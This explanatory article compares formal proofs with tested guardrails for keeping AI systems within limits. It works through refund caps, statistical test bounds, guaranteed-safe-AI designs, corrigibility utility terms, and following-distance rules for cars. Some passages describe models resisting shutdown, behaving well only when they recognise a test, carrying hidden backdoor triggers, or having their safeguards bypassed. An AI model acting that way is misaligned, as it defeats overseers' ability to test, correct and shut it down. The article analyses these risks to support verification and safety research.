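# Formal guarantees and empirical guardrails for AI behaviour under distribution shift

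## What formal guarantees and guardrails each claim

Companies that use an AI system usually need it to stay within limits. A bank's chatbot should not reveal one customer's balance to another, and a shop's AI assistant should not hand out money freely. To support the claim that a system will stay within such limits, developers can either prove it mathematically or build checks, test them on many cases and report how often the checks fail.

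A *formal guarantee* is a proved statement that a property holds in every case that a stated model covers, under stated assumptions. A *guardrail* is a check around or inside an AI system that blocks or changes unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. Some engineers prove properties of guardrails, so a guardrail can itself have a formal guarantee. Researchers disagree about how much of an AI system's behaviour proofs can cover, and about how far to trust measured error rates for the rest.

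### One refund rule, checked in three ways

A shop might let an AI agent handle refunds. An agent is a large language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more of it) with access to software tools, in this case including one that pays customers back. *Understanding Cedar policies*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, requires of such a tool that only the user "John" can process refunds and that refunds are limited to $500 or less. A *specification* is a precise statement of which behaviour is acceptable.

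The shop could use a second language model to enforce the rule. This judge model reads the conversation and the proposed refund, then gives a verdict. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *neural guardrail* for a check whose verdict comes from a trained model. It describes such checks as inductive, because the model generalises from examples and nobody can derive its verdict on a new message from written rules. The shop therefore has to measure how often the judge model errs.

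A *symbolic guardrail* enforces explicit rules with ordinary code. AWS writes the refund rule in Cedar, an open-source language for stating who may do what, and limits the amount with `context.input.amount < 500`. The product described in AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* intercepts all agent traffic through its gateway and evaluates each request before the tool runs. The check depends on a name and a number, so if a customer's sad story persuades the agent to request $900, the gateway still refuses.

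A formal guarantee requires a proof of a statement such as "no request for more than $500 ever goes through", not just code that looks right. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how to prove statements about rules written in the Cedar language. A compiler translates the rules into logical formulas, and a solver (a program that searches for values that make a formula true) looks for a request that one set of rules allows and another denies. If the solver establishes that no such request exists, the two sets agree on every possible request, including those nobody thought to test. The method depends on limiting what Cedar users can express, according to *Cedar* (2024), the paper on the language's design.

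Applying the method to the refund rule would expose a mismatch between AWS's English version and its code. If the rule were written a second time with "less than or equal to 500", the solver would return a request from John for exactly $500, which the English permits and the code denies. A tester who sampled a few hundred past refunds might never see a request for that amount.

Even for the shop's $500 limit, confidence rests partly on proofs and partly on testing. Disselkoen and colleagues wrote a compact model of Cedar in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. They proved, among other things, that the model denies a request whenever any "forbid" rule matches it or no "permit" rule does. The proofs cover only the model, while AWS ships a different program, written in another language and roughly ten times as long. The team compares the two on millions of random inputs. They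 found four bugs while working on the proofs and 21 more through the random testing.

A system can also combine the two kinds of guardrail. AWS lets its users write rules that depend on a guardrail's score, such as a score for how much a message resembles an attack. Someone could prove that the code applies a rule's threshold correctly, but if a trained classifier produces the score, that proof would not show that the score is right.

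### Every case, or cases like these

A formal guarantee is a claim that a system *f* meets a specification *S* for every input *x* in the model. A test result is a record that *f* violated *S* in *k* of *n* cases from some source *D*. People want to use this record of past behaviour to predict future behaviour.

A statistical guarantee is a theorem that, with a stated confidence, the chance of a fresh case from *D* violating *S* is at most some small number ε. Suppose the shop runs its judge model on 3,000 independent refund requests and finds no error. If the true error rate were one in 1,000, the probability of seeing no errors would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 percent. The shop may therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, an error rate below one in 1,000. The reasoning is as rigorous as the Cedar proofs, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular refund is handled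 correctly. It also requires future requests to come from the same source *D* as the 3,000 tested.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) groups together systems that are guaranteed to meet a specification and systems that are guaranteed to meet it with a certain probability. According to *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop organised by Rajeev Alur of the University of Pennsylvania, worst-case proofs are hard to scale and need assumptions about the environment, while probabilistic guarantees suit complex systems better but can miss rare events and are brittle when the inputs change.

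*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts those assumptions in a *world model*, a mathematical description of the environment. Any proof about the system's behaviour is relative to that model. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks the system, or a single action, against the specification; for the Cedar rules, it is the solver. The $500 cap hardly needs a world model, since it concerns a number inside the request. The rule "Never refund a customer who has kept the goods" does need one, because it concerns parcels, warehouse scans and what people do at home. A proof about that rule would hold only as far as the model described those things correctly. The paper describes this as the difference between checking a system's outputs and checking their outcomes.

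### Sound and complete

A guardrail is *sound* if it never approves anything forbidden, such as a bad refund, and *complete* if it approves everything permitted. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026), a preprint on the limits of filters for language models, uses "permissive" for complete and "exact" for a guard that is both.

It is easy to make a guardrail sound by blocking every refund, or complete by allowing every refund, but the first is useless to a shop that owes refunds and the second is unsafe. Some real rules do block everything. AWS's emergency-shutdown rule, meant for incidents and maintenance, forbids every user from taking any action on any resource. The refund rule with its strict "less than" lies between these extremes. It is sound but slightly incomplete relative to the English sentence, because it refuses requests for exactly $500.

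How complete a sound guardrail can be depends on what it can observe. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a formal treatment of when people may rely on AI systems, gives the general condition that a sound guardrail may accept an action only if the action is acceptable in every possible world that fits the guardrail's observations. Under the rule about kept goods, a guardrail with access to the amount and the customer's name but not to warehouse records cannot rule out that the customer still has the coat, so to be sound it has to refuse everyone. With a reliable warehouse scan, it could pay the customers whose parcels have arrived.

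Neural guardrails generally guarantee neither soundness nor completeness. Their developers choose a threshold, and a stricter one blocks more forbidden content but also more permitted content. Amer and colleagues prove that for some rules no program can be both sound and complete. They also object to treating refusals as harmless, because a filter that blocks permitted information may block a warning that someone needed.

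### Three sources of failure

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers used to train or test a system and the cases it handles in use. In *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) express it as an inequality between the joint distributions P(*X*, *Y*) in training and in use, where *X* is the input and *Y* is the correct answer. Their example is an image classifier that was trained on photographs of chairs and bicycles and then has to recognise them in paintings.

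Suppose the shop tested its judge model on complaints about shoes, and in spring it starts to sell furniture. Customers now send new kinds of messages, about missing bolts and scratched tabletops, but the right verdict on any given message is the same as before. The inequality also covers a less visible change. If the shop shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30, customers send the same messages and the right verdicts change. Neither change is malicious, and after either one the error rate could rise, fall or stay the same. The theorem about the 3,000 requests still holds, but only for shoe buyers under the old returns window. A system can also cause the shift itself. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a safety record for self-driving cars may no longer apply once human drivers get used to the cars and drive more aggressively around them.

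An *adversarial input* is one that somebody chooses in order to make the system or its guardrail fail. Suppose a customer who still has a $400 coat claims that it arrived torn and that he posted it back. The judge model rejects the claim, so he rewrites the story and tries again. If the judge wrongly accepts one false story in 1,000, a fraudster who submits 1,000 false stories at random has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one accepted. Real fraudsters do better than random because they keep whatever nearly worked. Attackers search for the worst case, which can be easy to find even when the average error rate is low, so the average is the wrong measure here. The symbolic rule doesn't detect the lie, but it keeps the loss on each request below $500.

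The same rule can address both fraud and accidents. Hong and colleagues give the example of a company that requires approval for refunds above $50. They call this a security requirement when the concern is an attacker and a safety requirement when the concern is an honest mistake.

*Semantic ambiguity* means that a request or rule can be read in more than one way, with different verdicts. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* advises against conditions of the form "A or B and C", such as "Allow a refund when the customer is a member or the item is damaged and the amount is under $500." Suppose a member asks for $2,000 back on an undamaged sofa. The rule denies the refund if the limit applies to everybody, but allows it if the limit applies only to damaged items. AWS also rejects "when the amount is reasonable", mainly because it has no definite reading. Even "limited to $500 or less"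 leaves open whether two refunds of $300 on one order are acceptable.

Better engineering of the guardrail does not help when the rule itself is ambiguous, as in the sofa example. A guardrail that fails under distribution shift or attack has missed the right verdict, but an ambiguous rule has no right verdict until somebody picks a reading, so testers have nothing to count errors against. Even if a programmer proves that the code enforces one reading perfectly, the shop's owner may have meant the other.

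Distribution shift and attacks affect proofs much less than they affect error rates. A guarantee that holds "for every request" does not depend on how often each request occurs, and an attacker cannot find an exception to it, as long as new requests still fall inside the proof's model. For example, the $500 cap applies whether a request comes from a furniture buyer or a fraudster.

### Four positions

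Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in powerful AI systems, and that above some level of risk developers should have to provide quantitative guarantees relative to an explicit world model. Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, more narrowly, want code to enforce the rules for an agent's actions that engineers can state exactly, and neural guardrails to cover the rest. Researchers in probabilistic verification and the statistics of machine learning seek proven bounds on error rates, and *Science of Safe AI* describes their methods as more feasible for complex systems. The companies that build the most capable models, and the makers of neural guardrails such as LlamaFirewall and NeMo Guardrails, rely in practice on testing their systems, inviting people to attack them and fixing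 the failures they find.

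## The case for mathematical proof over testing

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to keep testing AI systems, and they count tests among the cheap methods worth using now. But they argue, partly on numerical grounds, that test results can't support a strong enough claim for a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

### How much a clean test record shows

If a system fails on a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that testers see no failure in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate consistent with a clean record. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the answer is roughly 3/*n*. The shop's 3,000 refund requests without a failure therefore supported a bound of one in 1,000. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that did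 not appear in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails. Even with that bound, a system that handles a million requests a day could fail once a day. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is "probably" below one per million miles. By the 3/*n* rule, the 95 percent bound is three per million miles. A car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without a failure.

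A clean record also applies to only one version of one system. Developers who retrain the model have to start a new record or argue that the change didn't matter. Dalrymple and colleagues expect proofs to be cheaper in the long run because a good specification and a good verification tool can be reused for many systems.

Engineers can sometimes establish low failure rates with fewer trials. If a car has two obstacle detectors that fail independently, each at most once in 1,000 cases, they fail together at most once in a million. About 3,000 failure-free trials of each detector can then replace 3 million trials of the pair. But this works only if the failures are independent, and fog can defeat a camera and a laser sensor at the same time. To measure directly how often the detectors fail together, testers would still need the 3 million trials.

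All of these, like the bound on the shop's judge model, stop holding when the source of cases changes. Dalrymple and colleagues think developers should assume the source will change, since powerful AI systems will themselves create situations nobody has seen before.

### Attackers, and systems that recognise a test

Testers and attackers search the same inputs for failures, and the attackers may be better at it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. A worse case is a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model to make it misbehave. Cryptographic techniques can make the trigger very hard to find for anyone who does not already know it.

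A system might also behave well because it has noticed it is being tested. The 3/*n* rule assumes that test cases and later cases come from the same distribution. If the system can tell them apart and acts differently, 3 billion clean trials would bound only its failure rate in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this as a possibility that experiments struggle to rule out, but they don't measure how often it happens.

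A proof that covered every input would cover adversarial inputs, backdoor triggers and inputs that don't look like a test. One argument for relying on theory comes from the history of bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers also rely on safety margins, inspections and tests of materials.

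### Proof as the only path

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only way to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work). Both later co-authored Dalrymple's paper.

One argument for proof over testing starts from Gödel's completeness theorem (not his incompleteness theorems). Under this theorem, any statement that is true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so, according to the argument, if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable, hostile AI may well find it.

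The argument is sound for a fully described finite machine, since one could in principle check every state. It gives a good reason to want a proof but doesn't show that one can be found in practice. A machine with 300 bits of memory has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof may exist but be too long to find. Engineers who fail to find a proof therefore haven't shown that a flaw exists. The attacker's search may also be too large to complete.

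One practical argument for proof is that proofs are hard to find but easy to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker for Metamath, a system for writing mathematics formally, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People could therefore let an AI they don't trust write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as the AI doesn't write the checker, because a correct checker won't accept a proof of a false theorem, however clever the AI is.

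Tegmark and Omohundro build on *proof-carrying code*, George Necula's 1990s proposal that a program come with a proof that it meets a specification. They want secure hardware to check the proof before running the program. Their example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make it and spreads it with drones. Under their scheme, the design software would release only designs with a safety proof. The data centre's chips, the DNA synthesiser and the drones would also each require a safety proof to operate, so the group would have to get past all of these checks.

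They expect the programs with proofs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms during training, and other AI tools would then translate these algorithms into code.

If all of this existed, a malicious user could not make the protected hardware do anything that its specification forbids. For that to work:

- someone must state the dangerous outcomes precisely, which is easy for "nobody logs in without valid credentials" and hard for "don't drive humanity extinct";
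- AI tools must be able to turn what a network has learned into code and prove things about that code;
- the hardware, its sensors and the proof checker must withstand physical tampering;
- every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware, worldwide, must adopt the standard.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" predicted in 2023 that the necessary tools would arrive soon. It cited an AI system from Meta that had proved 82.6 percent of Metamath's theorems in 2022. It also listed automated verification of programs, provably reliable sensors and a theory of tamper detection as open problems.

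### Guaranteed safe AI, step by step

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more flexible version that accepts guarantees of different strengths. They define *guaranteed safe AI* as a family of designs with a specification, a world model and a verifier. One of their examples, a self-driving car, shows how these parts fit together.

The engineers begin with the specification. For the car, it is a ranked rulebook, so that avoiding a pedestrian can outrank staying in lane. Formally, a specification is a function ψ that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π and a world model *m*. The policy is the rule the car uses to choose an action based on what it has observed so far. The number could be the probability that the car never hits anyone.

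The engineers then build the world model, which covers roads, weather, other vehicles and people. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. The set lets the engineers represent what they don't know. If nobody knows how likely a pedestrian is to step off the kerb, the model can include every course she might take, and the verifier has to account for all of them. Enlarging the set makes the model more credible, but it also makes the proof harder to obtain.

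The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, *m*), and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range. Under the proposal, society would choose that range through public deliberation. Successful verification produces a certificate, such as a proof that in every world *m* allows, the car following π satisfies the rulebook with at least a stated probability. Anyone with a checker can confirm the certificate without trusting the manufacturer.

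Because the proof is relative to the model *m*, Dalrymple and colleagues show how to account for errors in the model. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proven property should hold for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this lower bound is 99.9 percent for 1,000 steps and 37 percent for a million. Someone also has to justify the value of ε, and whether world models can be that accurate is disputed.

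The authors grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives a selection of their levels.

| Component | Low levels | Middle levels | High levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification (0 to 7) | 2: rules in plain language that a black-box AI interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for a few limited properties | 7: a complete account of what people might want in every context |
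| World model (0 to 5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure |

The shop's judge model from the refund example, which applies its own reading of a written rule, is at level 2 for specifications. The $500 cap is at level 3, and it also reaches level 5 for world models because it holds whatever the customer has done. A very narrow rule can therefore get a high grade for its world model. For the verifier, the paper requires at least level 8, where a search of limited length has a known bound on how much it left uncovered. Expert attacks and automated searches for failures, however thorough, fall below level 8 unless they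 come with such a bound.

Engineers can mix levels within one system. They might model the car's brakes in great detail and its pedestrians only loosely.

The verifier will often find no proof. Engineers can then settle for a weaker guarantee, such as a proven limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that provably approaches the true limit as the computer runs longer. They can also shorten the period the proof has to cover, so that the system must pass verification again before it continues. An output that fails verification never takes effect, and withholding it is harmless if it is a refund or a piece of code.

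A car on a motorway can't stop making decisions when its world model is wrong. The proposed design therefore includes monitors that detect signs of such errors and a backup controller that brings the car to a safe state. The backup has its own shorter set of rules and a world model with weaker assumptions, so that it still works when the main model has failed.

If its premises held, guaranteed safe AI would give a regulator a ceiling on the probability of harm, with every assumption open to inspection. The premises are:

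- the specification captures the harms that people care about;
- the world model includes every effect that matters to the specification;
- the verifier is sound and finishes in a useful amount of time;
- nothing the AI system does can bypass the verifier;
- the monitors notice when the world departs from the model, and the backup works.

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that accurate models, precise specifications and large-scale verification are all serious unsolved problems. They hope AI systems will do much of this work, such as a theorem prover that learns only mathematics and computer science and has no contact with the outside world. ARIA, the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, set up the Safeguarded AI programme to develop the approach. The paper also names smaller projects that would be useful even if the larger plan failed, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot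 make certain pathogens and AI chips that work only in permitted places.

### Five conditions on an agent's objectives

A complete specification of what people want may never exist. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) pursues the smaller goal of making an agent *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi puts the conditions for corrigibility into the quantity that the agent maximises, rather than checking the agent's actions from outside.

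Nayebi begins by explaining why a simple reward-maximiser is not corrigible. Shutdown ends all future reward, so its value to the agent is zero. Whenever the agent expects positive reward from continuing, it does better by avoiding shutdown.

The alternative is set in a one-round game. An assistant sees part of the situation, sends the human a message and then makes one of three moves. It can act at once, which disables the off switch. It can propose an action and wait. Or it can switch itself off. If it waits, the human, who also sees only part of the situation, approves the action or switches the assistant off. Five utility terms score the round:

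1. *Deference* (*U*₁) is +1 if the assistant waits, and −1 if it acts at once or switches itself off.
2. *Switch access* (*U*₂) is 0 if the expected chance that the off switch works stays the same, and falls towards −1 as that chance changes.
3. *Truthfulness* (*U*₃) is +1 if every message is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. *Caution* (*U*₄) is 0 if the assistant expects no change in a set of side measures, such as whether the power stays on, and falls towards −1 as the average change grows.
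5. *Task usefulness* (*U*₅) is the ordinary value of the outcome, somewhere between −*B* and *B*.

The assistant maximises the sum α₁*U*₁ + α₂*U*₂ + α₃*U*₃ + α₄*U*₄ + α₅*U*₅. The weights must decrease from α₁ to α₅, and they must also satisfy three inequalities:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + *B*α₅
- α₄ > (2*B*/|*c*|)α₅, where *c* is the smallest caution penalty other than zero.

For example, let *B* be 1 and let the smallest caution penalty be 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then meet all the conditions. If the assistant acts without asking, *U*₁ drops from +1 to −1, which lowers its score by 68 points. The most it could gain is 44 points on truthfulness, 21 on caution and 2 on the task, or 67 in total, so it always does better by waiting. The same kind of comparison shows that the assistant never gains overall by lying or causing an avoidable side effect.

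Nayebi proves that in this game every optimal assistant waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth, causes no measured side effects and pursues its task only within those limits. The proof requires that the five terms are exactly right, that the assistant maximises their sum perfectly, and that a truthful message with no measured side effect is always available.

Corrigibility in this sense doesn't make the assistant useful. In one of Nayebi's examples, acting is worth −2, shutdown is worth −1 and the human approves everything. The assistant does all that corrigibility requires, but the outcome is still the worst available. To show that the human is better off, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the assistant off whenever the proposed action is worse than shutdown, and that shutdown does no harm on average.

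### When the agent learns its objectives

In practice, a developer would have to train a model to estimate the five terms. Nayebi extends the theorem to this case and shows that the probability of a violation is at most *C*(ε₁ + 4ε₂). Here ε₁ measures how far the assistant's choices fall short of the best possible, ε₂ is the error in the learned total, and *C* shrinks as the gaps between the weights grow. With the weights above, *C* is about 11. For this bound to fall below 1 percent, even an assistant that always made the best possible choice would need a learned total within about 0.0002 of the true one, on a scale that runs from −101 to 57.

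The guarantee is still vulnerable to distribution shift through ε₂. The paper's abstract uses mean-squared error, an average that developers can estimate by testing. The theorem instead assumes a limit on the largest error over *all* possible histories, including any that an attacker might construct. Tests on a sample of histories can't establish such a limit. Nayebi acknowledges that data coverage and generalisation remain a problem, and suggests ways to estimate the terms in language models, such as factual-accuracy tests for truthfulness, but reports no experiments.

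Nayebi then extends the result to many rounds, and to agents that create other agents, which must inherit the five terms. The premises become much harder to meet. A violation in one round might increase reward in later rounds, so the proof works only if the agent gives little weight to later rounds. Each round's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, and γ must be below 1/3 unless the size of rewards is limited.

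The true limit on γ is even lower. Each of the first four weights is at least α₄, so the proof has to allow for later rounds worth more than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ), while the caution term protects less than α₄. This requires γ to be below 1/9, and an agent with such a low discount factor hardly plans ahead. The bound on violations also grows quickly with the number of rounds. For ten rounds at γ = 1/3, it contains a factor of 29,524, and the factor is larger for smaller γ.

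The theorem's guarantee of a net benefit over many rounds is nearly vacuous. It requires an expected task value of at least *B* in every round without a violation, but *B* is the maximum, so the condition can hold only when the expected value equals *B* exactly. The formula then allows no error. The one-round results do not have this problem.

Nayebi calls the framework the first implementable one with guarantees of this kind. Holtman's earlier paper *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) describes a different design, a safety layer that makes an agent accept changes to its goals, and proves that the layer works in "non-hostile universes". In a hostile universe, something may be strong enough to break the layer.

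Nayebi also addresses that danger, asking whether anyone could check an agent after an attacker has rewritten it. No program can do this for every agent and every environment. For any computer program, someone could build an agent that idles while it runs the program and misbehaves as soon as the program stops. A checker that could tell whether this agent ever misbehaves could also tell whether the program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can do that. The result concerns arbitrary agents over unlimited time, so someone may still prove that a particular agent is safe.

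Nayebi offers a check that runs in a practical amount of time when the number of steps is fixed. It simulates the agent repeatedly and adds random noise to protect private data. The agent passes as safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below one in four. The paper defines a safe agent as one whose probability of a violation is zero, yet an agent that misbehaves in one run out of ten would usually pass. A stricter threshold would help, but the check would still rely on sampling, so the 3/*n* rule would apply to it too.

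## The case for proving a few rules about an agent's actions

Nayebi's proofs concern the agent itself, including what it values and how well it pursues those values. The shop from the refund example may not need to prove anything about its agent. The agent can pay out money only through the refund tool, so if ordinary code checks every call to that tool, the shop can prove a limit on its payments however the agent works internally. Engineers who constrain an agent's actions this way also have far less to specify than Dalrymple and colleagues do, since a rule about payments doesn't require an account of everything people care about.

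### Proof by invariant

A fraudster who wants $998 can get around the shop's $500 refund cap by asking for $499 twice. To prevent this, the shop can keep a running total of the refunds on each order and allow a new refund only if it keeps the total within the price of the order.

This gives the shop an *invariant*, a condition that is true at the start and that every allowed step preserves. Take an order that cost $600, and let *T* be the total refunded on it so far. Before any refund, *T* is 0, so *T* ≤ 600. Suppose *T* ≤ 600 and the agent requests a refund of *a* dollars. If *T* + *a* ≤ 600, the gateway pays and the new total is still within the limit. Otherwise, the gateway refuses and the total doesn't change. So the limit holds after any number of requests.

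The general argument has the same two steps. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and the actions that lead from one to another. They show that the starting state is safe, and that every permitted action taken in a safe state leads to another safe state. By induction, all reachable states are safe.

This proof doesn't depend on how the language model behaves, because the model only chooses which action to request next, and the second step covers every possible choice. The shop won't refund more than $600 on that order even if it switches to a cheaper model, starts selling furniture, or receives a message from someone who is very good at tricking language models.

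It is often hard to find a condition that the system can always preserve. The refund gateway can simply refuse to act, but a moving car can't, so its engineers need a condition that rules out a collision now and leaves the car enough room to avoid one later. "The car isn't touching anything" is too weak, because it holds for a car travelling at 30 metres per second, one metre behind a parked lorry, and no driver could prevent that crash.

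### A following distance for cars

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, derived such a condition at Mobileye, a company that develops driving systems. They were motivated partly by the amount of driving that testing would require. They put the rate of fatal accidents in the United States at about one per million hours of human driving and want self-driving cars to be a thousand times safer. They estimate that showing this by test driving would take 30 billion miles (the 3/*n* rule gives nearer 90 billion).

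A simulator doesn't solve the problem either. It may predict accidents very well for one version of the driving software and still miss that the next version confuses human drivers with an odd manoeuvre.

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns five common-sense rules into mathematics:

1. Don't run into the car ahead.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way when others fail to give it.
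4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another, do so.

The rule about the car ahead leads to a minimum following distance. Two cars travel in one lane, the rear car at speed *v* and the front car at speed *u*. In the worst case, the front car brakes at the model's maximum rate, *h*. The rear car has a reaction time ρ, during which it may be accelerating at a rate *a*. Then it brakes at a gentler rate *b* until it stops.

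Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the reaction time is 0.5 seconds, and *a*, *b* and *h* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s².

- During the reaction time, the rear car covers *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² = 15.25 m and speeds up to 31 m/s.
- While braking, it covers (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) = 31²/8, or about 120.1 m.
- The front car covers *u*²/(2*h*) = 30²/16 = 56.25 m before it stops.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of 15.25 + 120.1 − 56.25, or about 79 m. In general, the safe distance is

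*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*h*),

or zero if this comes out negative.

If the cars' stopping points are far enough apart, the cars can't touch in the middle of the manoeuvre, because the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars have the same speed, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

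Most of the 79 m comes from the assumption that the front car brakes twice as hard as the rear car. If both braked at 8 m/s², about 19 m would be enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the rear car would need 135 m. The proof doesn't cover a front car that brakes harder than *h*, so assuming a larger *h* makes the rule safer, but it also slows traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the assumed braking rates.

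The distance alone is not an invariant, because when the front car brakes, the gap shrinks and the required distance grows, so the rear car will sometimes be too close through no fault of its own. RSS also prescribes a response. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the reaction time, and must then brake at a rate of at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the gap is still unsafe, it must stay stopped. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, states the resulting condition, which ensures that the car never runs into the one ahead: at every moment, either the gap is safe or the car is carrying out a response that it began while the gap was safe.

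In heavier traffic, the car can do the calculation separately for each neighbour. Each calculation gives an upper limit on the car's acceleration, and the car satisfies them all by obeying the lowest. This works only because the rules never require a car to speed up. If a rule required it to speed up when a neighbour approached quickly from behind, the car might have to speed up for that neighbour and brake for another.

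The theorem guarantees that the car won't cause an accident of the kinds the rules cover. If every driver followed the rules, there would be no collisions. But the car can still be in a crash that another driver causes. In the middle lane of a busy motorway, it can do nothing if the cars beside it swerve into it, and a rule against getting into that position would keep the car off the road.

### Wrapping a proof around an unproved controller

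A modern self-driving car chooses its route and speed with software that includes neural networks, and proving that this software obeys RSS would be very hard. Hasuo describes the *simplex architecture*, which avoids the need for such a proof. It divides the work much like Dalrymple and colleagues' monitors and backup controller. An advanced controller, which can be arbitrarily complex, drives the car until the RSS conditions are about to fail. A decision module then hands control to a simple baseline controller, which carries out the prescribed response. The safety proof has to cover only the decision module and the baseline controller.

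The guarantee covers only situations for which somebody has written a rule. Each rule applies to one kind of scenario, such as two cars in a single lane, and needs its own proof. Real roads present a great many such scenarios. Where no rule applies, the advanced controller acts without a guarantee. The decision module also relies on measurements of other cars' speeds and positions, which often come from neural networks.

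The proofs have become more rigorous. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) noted that the existing proofs were written by hand and could easily contain mistakes in the harder scenarios. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) had criticised RSS for giving its rules as equations of motion, from which nobody could derive logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly addresses both complaints. It restates RSS for KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions, and proves that no collisions occur in the direction of travel. It also converts the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof.

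### Explicit rules for language-model agents

Code can also check the actions of an agent that books flights or updates records, but someone has to write down the rules first. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for the safety and security of agents and found that 85 percent contain no rule precise enough to check. Most have no rules at all. One benchmark, for example, requires the agent to refuse to forge a passport but gives it no rule that safety takes priority over the user's request.

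The researchers then examined which requirements in three benchmarks ordinary code could enforce. The benchmarks involve an airline's customer-service agent, a voice assistant in a car, and an assistant for medical records. The medical-records benchmark had no safety policy, so language models generated one. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 percent. Of these, 88 needed only simple measures, such as checking the arguments of a tool call, restricting the format of the model's output, asking the user to confirm through a fixed dialogue, or replying with a prewritten message. The other five needed rules about the order of tool calls or about where information may flow.

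The remaining 33 requirements concern things like the agent's tone, whether it makes up facts, and common sense. An airline rule against offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it" depends on what counts as asking. The airline could instead block compensation until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". Code can enforce that, but a customer who writes "I want my money back" would be denied it, so the guardrail would be far from complete.

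In the final part of the study, agents attempted the benchmark tasks with and without the coded checks. The model received the full policy in its instructions in both conditions.

| Agent and model | Requirements code can enforce | Runs with a violation, without checks | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline service, GPT-4o | 42 of 51 | 52% | 36%, 48% |
| Airline service, GPT-5 | 42 of 51 | 20% | 68%, 70% |
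| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 17 of 18 | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 34 of 57 | 23% | 59%, 67% |

With the checks switched on, the violation rate was zero in every row. This follows from how the researchers defined a violation, which was any call that one of their checks would have rejected, since the checks block those calls. The rate doesn't cover requirements that code can't enforce, or 11 of the 34 enforceable medical rules. The researchers didn't add those 11 as new checks, mostly because the rules required a doctor's knowledge, such as the right dosage units.

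The figures for completed tasks are more informative, because guardrails could have raised or lowered them. The agents completed more tasks with guardrails, although many people expect guardrails to get in the way. The gains for the in-car and medical agents are statistically significant. The airline agent completed six more tasks out of 50 with GPT-4o and one more with GPT-5, which could easily be chance. After reading the logs, Hong and colleagues suggest that a refused call helps because the agent learns from the error message what it did wrong and tries something else, whereas an unguarded agent would have finished with the wrong result.

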